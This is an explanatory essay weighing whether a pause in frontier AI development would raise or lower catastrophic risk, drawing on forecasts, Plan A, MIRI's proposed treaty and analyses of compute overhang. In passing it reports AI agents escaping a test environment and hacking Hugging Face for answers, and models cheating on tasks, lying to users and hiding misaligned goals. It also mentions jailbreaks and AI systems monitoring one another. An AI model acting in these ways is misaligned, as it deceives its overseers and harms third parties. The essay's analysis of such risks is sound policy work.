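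Pausing training would not make the powerful models that already exist any safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of AI pacing, separates the danger of advancing the frontier, which a pause removes while it lasts, from the danger of existing systems, which continues. In the slow scenario, the existing systems are weak. But a pause imposed in December 2026 would leave in place systems like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which are hard to call merely capable assistants. The pause might also end with a large stock of unused chips and better training methods that anyone could use to catch up quickly.

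An example with invented numbers shows how these differences could eliminate the whole gap. Suppose a forecaster is sure that progress will be rapid without a pause and accepts the panel's medians of 10% and 2% for 2100.

1. The forecaster attributes half of the 8-point gap to AI being inherently harder to improve in the slow world. A pause can't reproduce that half, so 4 points remain.
2. Developers responsible for three quarters of the danger obey the pause, which leaves 3 points.
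3. The others gain ground and take more risks, which adds 1 point and leaves 2.
4. The pause ends with a rush to use the accumulated chips and methods, which adds 1.5 points.

The pause then lowers risk by 0.5 points, a sixteenth of the original 8-point gap. If the final rush added 2.5 points instead, the same forecaster would expect the pause to raise risk by 0.5 points. Another forecaster could preserve most of the 8 points, for instance by assuming that everyone obeys the pause and that it ends gradually. The panel's forecasts are compatible with a pause either raising or lowering risk.

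A pair of medians can also conceal people who think slow progress is the more dangerous kind. Suppose that three forecasters give these probabilities of catastrophe:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 20% |
| Third forecaster | 12% | 8% |
| Median | 2% | 10% |

The medians match the real ones for 2100, but the third forecaster expects slow progress to raise the risk by 4 points. This person might believe that rapid progress would put one careful company far ahead, while slow progress would give dozens of careless ones time to catch up. To find such people, one has to calculate the difference between each person's two answers before combining the results.

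### Forecasts that compare policies

A question that describes a policy can avoid the confusion about causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put such questions to 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm over the next five years. The study's examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the death of 10% of humanity.

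The experts gave probabilities for two futures. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post summarizing the study, organizations and governments in "business as usual" continue their existing practices but add no further protections specific to AI. With "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, the probability was above 5% for all 24 and remained above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

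This does compare two policies, and it suggests that experts think ordinary safety measures would help but leave considerable danger. It can't be extended to a pause, because the description of the second future assumes that the efforts are practical and cost-effective, and opponents dispute that a pause would be either. The second future also contains no halt, so an expert who expected one to drive development abroad would have had no occasion to say so.

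A much smaller exercise in 2023 came closer to addressing whether a pause would raise or lower risk. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute soon after the institute published its letter calling for a pause. About 20 people took part, some professional forecasters and others experts in AI or policy, and on average only 5 or 6 answered each question. Many questions asked for the probability of some development both with and without a particular policy (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*). This method is related to, but simpler than, the conditional trees that the Forecasting Research Institute was working on at about the same time.

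Participants expected restrictions on AI systems' access to models to lower the chance that agents built on language models would improve the software around themselves from 90% to 67%. If the United States also banned the release of powerful open models, they put the chance at 60%.

Limits on computing power for training were the policy closest to a pause. Participants' median probability that more than ten developers would be at the front of the field in 2030 was 51% without such limits and 68% with them. Some reasoned that a cap would stop the leading labs from pulling ahead on computing power, which would let others catch up. Aldred points out that more labs at the front could mean a more intense race.

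The group nevertheless concluded that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm from a more crowded race. This is an early case of forecasters trying to weigh two opposite effects of one policy. But they gave a number only for the growth in the number of labs, not for the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with ten or fewer leading labs and 26% with more than ten. Compute limits raise the chance of having more than ten by 17 percentage points, so they add 0.17 × 6, or about 1 point of risk. The limits would then reduce risk overall only if slowing progress removed more than 1 point. If the risk with more than ten labs were 50% instead, the extra labs would add about 5 points. The group's conclusion may well be right, but it depends on how much the number of labs matters and how much slowing helps, and Aldred gives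 no estimate of either. The workshop's median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 2%, but there were no separate estimates for worlds with and without the limits.

Something other than the limits may explain part of the difference between 51% and 68%. The participants thought the United States was three times as likely to restrict computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first (30% against 10%). Forecasters imagining a world with limits may therefore also have imagined a recent catastrophe, and the number of labs in that world could differ for other reasons. The workshop's figures for leading developers are also hard to reconcile. Participants gave a median of 4 leading developers, with an upper quartile of 7, when transformative AI arrives (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did). Yet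 the median estimate of the chance of more than ten in 2030 was 51% even without limits. The questions differed in wording and probably in who answered them, and with 5 or 6 people answering each, one or two different answers could move a median a long way.

The organizers had prepared four futures, one of which was a lasting pause. In the participants' story of how it might happen, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians around the world, and the scandal builds support for an international treaty against very large training runs. China, at least five years behind and dependent on foreign chips, agrees in exchange for access to them. The participants thought such cooperation unlikely, giving a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring openness about large training runs. Amodei, however, estimates that China is now rarely more than a year behind.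 With so small a gap, American limits could change who leads as well as how many labs are at the front, and the workshop's forecast of the number of labs doesn't cover who leads.

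## Why do many experts expect a pause to lower the risk?

Experts who expect a pause to lower the risk usually think developers are learning to make AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to make it safe or to check whether it is. They argue that a pause would give safety researchers, testers, security staff and governments time to catch up, and that developers would then take less risk each time they moved to a more capable system.

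In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith argues that safe development depends on being able to make each new level of AI safe, to measure and forecast the danger, and to hold development back when safety requires it. If developers lack the time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, he argues, eventually one will. He says that people who accept that this could happen but reject restraint are in effect planning to die in the cases where restraint is necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

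As an invented example, suppose five more levels of capability lie between today's AI and superintelligence, and rushing to each one carries a 5% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving all five is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the total risk is 22.6%. If a year of safety work before each level cuts the risk there to 3%, the total falls by 8.5 points to 14.1%. But a single pause before one level, after which the race resumes, only cuts the total to 21%. For this reason, Carlsmith prefers limits that apply at every new level to one long halt.

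### What the argument assumes

The case for a pause depends on the danger coming from moving on too soon. Most technologies become safer because people use them and fix what breaks. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explains why he doesn't expect this to work for advanced AI. A capable system whose goals differ from its makers' might hide the difference until it no longer needed to, so the worst failures might appear only when it was too late to fix them. People who think such failures will be visible early, or that AI will be easy to align, have much less reason to want extra time.

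For a pause to lower the risk, researchers must also be able to learn things they wouldn't have learned without it, and governments must use the time to prepare. The forecasting panel described in the last section provides some support for the condition about governments. Its members thought rapid progress was more dangerous partly because it leaves institutions less time to adapt.

Finally, somebody has to act on what the researchers find. If a halt ends on a fixed date regardless of their findings, or if inspectors approve a system that only seems safe, the risk at the next level could stay at 5%. The argument also assumes that the pause creates no new dangers, which people who expect it to backfire dispute.

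### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith thinks it is easier for rivals to stop than people often assume, because a country may do better by holding back if its rival does too. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, holding back raises the risk from 50% to 60%. If the rival holds back, doing the same lowers it from 50% to 10%. So even with the same beliefs about AI, one country's restraint can raise or lower the risk, depending on what the other does.

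Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Carlsmith doesn't claim that real governments are in one. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would rush ahead no matter what others did, and wouldn't want a mutual pause.

Even a perfect pause would leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers that AI might remove. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year, and the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. He roughly estimates that delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

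Only the 0.1% counts toward a pause's effect on catastrophic risk, and only if the question covers catastrophes of every kind. Individual deaths are a separate drawback of waiting, like the delayed medicines in the earlier doctor example, but they can decide whether a pause is worthwhile. Carlsmith discusses work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today and put their yearly risk of death at 2.5%. Bostrom concluded that they would gain from a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% is too high and that future generations should count too, but he agrees that the key question is how fast the risk falls. He criticizes advocates who would pause over a 1% risk or demand something like a formal proof of safety before resuming.

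Carlsmith is less confident about pauses in the real world. Better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an illegal project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth of it in about four and a half. Inspectors can find large data centers but can't easily find people thinking about algorithms. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years. He also thinks those first years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

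Resuming safely would also be difficult. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's evidence that its next model is safe and keep the company's secrets. An international body would need staff from rival countries, and the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach Beijing. Governments could share their methods openly, but the leader would then lose its advantage and secret projects would get better algorithms.

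Carlsmith concedes that restraint could make things worse overall. His main worry is that enforcing it internationally would concentrate power, especially if development moved into a single project or one country used military dominance to stop everyone else. He also worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, that a clumsy attempt could provoke a backlash, that delayed AI progress could arrive all at once, and that the world would stay exposed to other risks for longer. He still supports building the ability to stop, because even a short or partial success could make a large difference. Having that ability would still allow people to reject a particular pause if its downsides were too great.

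### Plan A

Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a detailed story about how restraint might work, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

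Plan A is mostly a slowdown, with two pauses inside it. Its central rule bans letting AI systems automate AI research so fast that humans lose control of its progress. Frontier development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two governments set up inspections. It then continues under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. It stops again later in the 2030s, once AI matches the best human experts, and does not resume until researchers solve alignment. Companies keep selling AI services and building data centers throughout, and the world economy roughly doubles every year.

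Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the US and China would check on each other. Few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in countries that the US or China can influence. Inspectors would watch the factories and trace existing chips through sales records and other evidence. The group thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of those chips. Both countries would then move their chips into data centers that the other can audit. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo says that governments could start sooner, at great cost, by switching the machines off and sending people to check that the chips are cold.

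Operators of training data centers would also have to publish what they do, including how they align each model. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous practices and for goals that a company or president had secretly built into a model. Each country would still regulate its own companies. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since it began, so that a new race wouldn't start with more computing power than before the deal.

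The group doesn't want to go slower than this, mainly because it expects the deal to break down eventually. Alexander points to the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. China might also hide the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. The group calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Carlsmith's halving time implies that a project with 1.5% of the computing power would match a frozen frontier after about four years. The two figures describe different events, and a secret project with few chips for experiments would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole industry has. But the safe length of a pause clearly depends heavily on the speed of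 algorithmic progress.

Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the interview reports that the people who wrote the plan see a 5% to 20% chance that something like it happens. It also reports that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. That estimate is at least 35 percentage points higher than the one under the plan, but the two may not be directly comparable.

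The subtraction fairly reflects Kokotajlo's view that Plan A would lower the risk, but the size of the reduction is doubtful. AI systems turning on people isn't quite the same outcome as a total catastrophe. The 15% also assumes that something like Plan A happens, which would mean governments had turned out to be unusually cooperative and alert, and that may account for some of the difference. Because he thinks Plan A is unlikely, it barely changes his overall outlook. If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and the risk without it is 50%, the total risk is (0.1 × 15%) + (0.9 × 50%) = 46.5%.

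Semafor compared the scenario to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Even if they did, they would have to decide when it is safe to proceed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A doesn't explain how they would do this, though it explains in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He expects regulators to argue case by case, at least at first, and thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that they approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably early on.

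### A longer and stricter halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, want to stop earlier and for longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total roughly measures the computing power used in training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

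The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it is necessary. They estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. They think the ban would be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and governments could rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

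| | Plan A | MIRI researchers' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Runaway automated AI research; all frontier development during two pauses | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence |
| What continues | AI services, new data centers, frontier training up to a rising ceiling | Existing models, specialized AI, smaller training runs using approved methods |
| Who regulates | Each country, with the other able to see | An international coalition led by the US and China |
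| How long | About a decade, or longer if alignment is unsolved | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
| Who does most of the safety research | AI systems as good as top human experts | People, because the authors distrust plans to automate it |

Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to be ready for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, erase the American lead, risk leaking secrets, hurt industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They still prefer it to the race, which they think might end with a handful of people controlling superintelligence. Others fear that such a pause would never end.

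The two groups are closer than the table suggests. In an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project said that a complete shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo says he might recommend a shutdown instead if he became convinced that a deal could stay stable for decades. MIRI's Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks Plan A as written would probably fail because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks it might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut AI development down.

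### Would researchers learn much during a pause?

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose objected to the same part of the argument for the opposite reason. Soares thinks alignment is too hard to solve quickly, whereas Belrose thought alignment research was going well and that a pause would interrupt it. Engineers rarely get complex things right the first time, so they build them, find faults and try again. Researchers who could only test their ideas on GPT-4 would lose that feedback. Belrose also pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study and produced mostly theory and small experiments, much of which proved of little use.

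If Belrose is right, the risk at each level in the earlier example stays at 5% however long developers wait. The pause then doesn't lower the risk, and even a small harm from it would raise the risk overall.

The years before 2020 are an imperfect guide, though, because researchers then had no capable models, and a pause would leave them with the ones that exist. How much a pause is worth depends on how much those models still have to teach. One simple way to picture this is a learning curve:

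share learned = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time researchers have spent on a generation of models and τ is a measure of how slowly the lessons come. Suppose a new generation normally arrives after six months, and a pause adds two years. If τ is two years, researchers would have learned 22% of what the current models could teach them without the pause and 71% with it. If τ is three months, they would already have learned 86%, and the pause could add only the remaining 14%. The numbers are invented, but people who disagree about the value of a pause may be disagreeing about τ.

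Kokotajlo's examples suggest that companies could do much more to make AI safe if they had more time. He says they probably still train their models partly on faulty tasks, such as coding problems that a model can solve only by cheating, which may teach it to cheat elsewhere. Companies know about the problem and are working on it, but they don't make it a priority because they are racing each other. With more time, they could clean up the data. They could also keep using models that reason in readable text, even if models with unreadable reasoning turned out to be several times more efficient.

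Scher and colleagues add that developers haven't stopped their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, despite trying hard. They also mention jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules. Belrose wouldn't accept jailbreaks as evidence, having argued that people can be manipulated too and that a model someone has fooled doesn't necessarily have bad goals.

The attack on Hugging Face is the most important recent evidence. It supports Belrose's objection to a pause in 2023 but weakens that objection to a pause today. In 2023 Belrose could argue that developers already aligned GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers had little left to learn from it. That argument is much harder to make about agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company in search of the answers. Researchers would have serious failures to investigate during a pause now,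 but only because OpenAI built stronger models, which a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have prevented. The attack also fits Amodei's change of mind about the value of extra time. It doesn't show that two years of study would fix the problem, or that the fix would work on the next generation of models.

Another reply is that a pause need not stop safety work. Carlsmith wants any restraint to leave room for research on real AI systems. A company that delays its next training run, as Anthropic did in November, can still study its finished models. Under Plan A, research could even speed up, because scientists outside the companies could see how the best models work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other is cutting corners.

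Belrose would answer that safety and capabilities research can't be separated so neatly. Training models on human feedback made them both better behaved and far more useful. An agency would have to either allow such work, and with it some capability progress, or ban it and lose some of the safety research that the pause was for. This objection applies more strongly to the MIRI researchers' agreement than to Plan A, because the agreement would allow new training only on a modest scale and with approved methods.

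The AI Futures Project's own role-playing exercises lend the objection some support. The group has run about 100 games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten of them began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and on average those went much better than the rest. But in roughly two games, the players limited computing power without being able to see what developers did with it. They kept lowering the limit to be safe, which left few researchers able to work with AI at all, and alignment hardly advanced in several years. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, development raced ahead, and misaligned AI took over. The players' beliefs largely decide how such games end, so the results show what informed people find plausible, not how often it would happen.

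AI systems might also do much of the safety research themselves, which could make a short pause far more useful. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, as good as people and thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. They would still need time for experiments and training runs, which don't speed up just because researchers think faster. Carlsmith similarly argues that time matters even if AI does nearly all the work.

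Scher and colleagues call relying on AI systems to do this research a gamble. The first systems able to do it might not be able to solve the hardest problems, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need to know that the AI was trying to help, or that they could get honest work out of it anyway, and Scher and colleagues doubt that developers could be sure of either. Plan A would address this with tight controls, such as having AI systems from different companies monitor one another, and would allow less supervised work only after researchers understood how the models came to be honest.

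These views lead to opposite advice about when to stop. Kokotajlo thinks the best time for a long pause is when AI can do expert research but is still weak enough to control. Scher and colleagues want to halt before AI can automate research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as limit training. AI may be close to that point or already past it, since Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build its successors when he called for slower progress in September.

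Some of MIRI's leaders want people to improve their own intelligence before doing the work. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, including the time the enhanced researchers would need for the work. Kokotajlo thinks raising the intelligence of the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, longer than he expects any deal to last.

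## Would a pause store up a sudden jump in capability?

Many people who expect a temporary pause to backfire worry about what happens when it ends. Extra chips (the hardware overhang) and better methods (the algorithmic overhang) could accumulate during the pause. The first developer to resume could use them all at once and build something far more capable than any system people had studied.

### Chips

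Suppose governments forbid training runs larger than today's largest. Companies still buy chips to run existing models for their customers, so the world's stock of computing power grows while the largest legal run stays the same size. When the ban ends, a developer with the same share of the world's chips as before can increase the size of its training runs in proportion to the growth in the stock.

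The research group Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* on October 29, 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. On November 18 it estimated that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

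If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, a two-year ban leaves room for a run 6.25 times as large as the last one. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. An older Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, gives an 11-fold increase over two years. Growth in the largest single data center, whose size Epoch AI says has doubled every seven months since August 2024, gives the same figure. At 2.5-fold a year, a six-week delay like Anthropic's leaves room for a run about 11% larger.

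Training runs would also have grown without the ban. Those for frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so two more years at that rate would have made them 25 times as large. The 6.25-fold jump equals only about 14 months of that growth.

A developer could jump further by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. A developer that quadrupled its share would get a 25-fold jump, which would only match the old trend. Exceeding the trend would take an even larger share, which a government might seize if the pause ended in a war.

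### Methods

Under a limit on model size, researchers could still develop many better methods on models below the limit. The gains from these methods multiply with those from chips. A training run with six times the computing power and methods ten times as efficient is equivalent to a run 60 times as large with the old methods.

Nobody knows precisely how fast methods improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and estimated an improvement of about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* looks at training instead and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The 60-fold figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is for reaching a level of capability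 that an earlier model has already reached, so it is more relevant to how fast small projects would catch up with the frontier during a pause than to how fast the frontier would advance afterward.

The table shows how much larger the first run after a two-year halt could be than the last run before it. The last two columns count better methods as extra computing power. In the second row, factories keep producing computing power at last year's rate. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold last year, three fifths of it is new, so two more years at the same output would add 1.2 times today's stock.

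| During the two years | Chips alone | With methods improving 3-fold a year | With methods improving 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 6.25 | 56 | 625 |
| Chip output stays at last year's level | 2.2 | 20 | 220 |
| Nobody makes more chips | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| No halt; training runs grow 5-fold a year | 25 | 225 | 2,500 |

Capping chip output removes about two thirds of the jump, and stopping it removes 84%. Chip controls can remove the hardware overhang but not the algorithmic one, so if methods improve tenfold a year, a world that made no chips could still see a 100-fold jump.

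The algorithmic overhang builds up fully only if the pause keeps developers from using new methods. If the rule only limits size, developers can keep using better methods to train better models at the limit. No algorithmic overhang then builds up, and the jump when the pause ends comes mostly from chips. But such a rule is barely a pause, because with methods growing ten times more efficient each year, the best legal model would improve as much as if the limit had risen tenfold.

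The rate of improvement would probably also change during a halt. Epoch AI notes in its post that some methods help more at larger scale. In one experiment, a transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the measured progress in methods may therefore come from scaling up a few old ideas, and that part would stop when scaling stopped. If that part were half of the total on a multiplicative scale, a tenfold annual rate would fall to about 3.2-fold, and the two-year gain from methods would fall from 100-fold to 10-fold. On the other hand, a method that looks only slightly better on small models could turn out to be far better on the first large model trained after the halt, causing an unexpected jump in capability.

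AI itself may speed up the discovery of better methods. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding-agent work done for OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled roughly every month. Researchers could keep using those agents to look for better methods throughout a ban on training, unless the ban also restricted how existing models are used.

### When a jump would raise the risk

In every row of the table that includes a pause, the first run afterward is smaller than the run developers would have reached by that date without a pause. Catching up brings development back toward the old trend but not above it. So if overhang makes a pause harmful, it must be because a sudden climb is more dangerous than a gradual one, or because researchers achieved too little during the pause to make up for it.

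*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post from August 2023, distinguishes two often confused claims: that overhang makes a pause less useful than it looks, and that overhang makes a pause harmful. Only the second implies that a pause raises risk. According to the post, that claim holds only if most alignment progress comes from studying models close to superhuman ability, and if capabilities rebound so fast after a pause that researchers know less when AI reaches a given level than they would have known without the pause.

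A simple calculation shows how fast the rebound would have to be. Let T be the time it would normally take to get from today's models to dangerous ones, P the length of the pause, and C the time the same climb takes afterwards. Count a year spent on steadily improving models as one unit of safety progress and a year spent on today's models as v units. Researchers make T units of progress without a pause and vP + C with one, so the pause leaves them better prepared if

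v > (T − C) / P

Suppose the climb in capability would take two years without a pause (T) and the pause lasts two years (P). If overhang shortens the climb to six months once the pause ends, the pause helps only if a year with today's models yields more than three quarters as much learning as a year with improving ones. If the climb takes a year, the threshold falls to one half. If development resumes at its old speed, any learning during the pause is a gain. Like any delay, the pause lowers risk over the next two years even where it raises total risk.

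Belrose and the post's author would choose different values for these numbers. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, which implies a low v, and expected a rapid rebound. The post's author doubts that developers could use up a large overhang in less than about a year, because some steps must be done in sequence. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman similarly argues that a lab would do better at a 10²⁸ FLOP run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run the year before. Labs also lose experience, revenue and staff while they wait, all of which help them advance. Stein-Perlman concludes that progress after a pause would fall somewhere between full catch-up and resuming at the old rate, but doesn't know where.

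The calculation covers only research time, but a jump could be dangerous for other reasons. When each generation is only a little stronger than the last, developers can use well-tested models to help check the new one, and governments can adjust to one set of abilities before the next arrives. Belrose blamed nearly all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI on sudden jumps, and people far more worried about AI agree that such jumps are dangerous. Stein-Perlman adds that time matters most near the end, when the models resemble the dangerous ones, and an overhang would shorten that period.

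But Belrose also assumed that progress without a pause would be gradual, which was easier to accept in 2023 than it is now that AI does a growing share of AI research. If automated research would get from today's models to dangerous ones in six months anyway, a pause would sacrifice little gradual progress. If overhang then cut those six months to three, a two-year pause would lose three months with improving models and gain two years with today's. It would still help as long as a year with today's models were worth more than an eighth of a year with improving ones. Overhang therefore gives the people most afraid of a sudden takeoff the least reason to reject a pause.

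There is some reason to expect a sudden jump after a pause. Automated researchers need chips for their experiments, and in its post Epoch AI describes a shortage of computing power as one thing that might keep AI from improving itself explosively. A large stock of idle chips would remove that limit.

### Has it happened before?

Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, looked for past technologies that had progressed steadily, paused because of an outside cause, and then grown rapidly back to the trend. He checked several hundred graphs, covering 135 entries in a database of technology costs and output, and 21 case studies of technological progress.

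The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers kept developing aircraft engines, including the jet. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stalled again. Building record-breaking cars is also a hobby that costs a few million dollars, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

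Fiber-optic cables appeared to fit the pattern better, with a pause and then a full recovery, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three improvements to work together. Heninger could not find comparable data on production costs for alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933.

Readers of the LessWrong copy, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships until it lapsed in 1936, as an example of overhang. One reader estimated that American aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found signs of overhang in the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies, and decided that the data weren't good enough to use. A naval historian in the discussion added that the United States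 would have built a great many ships in a war with Japan whether or not there had been a treaty.

Heninger concludes that overhang is not the most likely result of an AI pause, and that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. I would put less weight on the search than Heninger does.

Almost none of the technologies in the databases faced a ban or outside interruption, so they couldn't have shown a rebound from one. Only a handful of cases are relevant, and one of them partly fits the rebound pattern.

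AI may also differ from the other technologies. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog expects that many technologies don't develop an overhang because research into the technology itself is the bottleneck. For AI the bottleneck might be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not frontier training stops. The current boom supports this. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), traces it to an unplanned overhang. By 2022 factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were available in digital form. Once ChatGPT showed what the chips could do, the industry shifted its production to AI, and AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. No pause came before that surge, so Heninger's search wouldn't have found it, but it shows that AI can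 advance very quickly on resources built up for another purpose.

### Would the chips keep coming?

Heninger also doubts that chip production would continue as before, because AI is one of the main markets for the chips. By contrast, jet engines kept improving while land speed records stood still, because racing cars were a negligible part of the jet engine market. If a pause drove away investors and sent talented people to other fields, the jump in capability afterward would be smaller. Some critics say a pause would end the investment boom altogether.

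Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI chip production would continue during a pause, at least for a while. Most AI chips don't belong to the few developers a frontier pause would bind, and customers want more chips than factories can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. According to Newman, even four-year-old chips have become more expensive to rent. A pause on training would leave this demand in place, although customers might lose interest if the models stopped improving.

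Funding is less certain. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and in June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five largest spenders were on track to spend more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. Spending that depends on borrowed money and confidence could fall quickly. If spending on chips stayed flat for two years, and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year as they have historically, the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow about 2.8-fold. If spending immediately fell by half, the stock would grow 1.9-fold.

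A short pause would have little effect on the supply of computing capacity because construction takes so long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes about two years to upgrade a chip factory significantly, and that the largest data centers are typically multi-year projects. Much of the capacity that would open during a two-year pause is therefore already under construction. The same delays would make a sudden jump less likely after a longer pause, because if investors had stopped building, developers would have to wait years for new capacity.

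### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, makes a different argument about overhang in *Press Play To Continue* (spring 2026). In his view, the world has been lucky that researchers have made each technical breakthrough about as soon as the available chips allowed, so development faces "little to no 'compute overhang'". Progress has to wait for new infrastructure, which gives people time to deal with the risks one at a time, and only a few large and visible companies can take part. He argues that a pause would put this at risk, because the industry that formed afterwards might not have the same limits.

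Newman, who describes a chip shortage, agrees that there is little spare computing power at present. But the shortage is across the market as a whole, and a single developer or government could still get a lot of computing power by taking it from other users. Leicht is right that the world has little overhang to begin with, so the size of any later jump depends almost entirely on what people do during the pause, namely whether they build chips and whether they allow research on methods.

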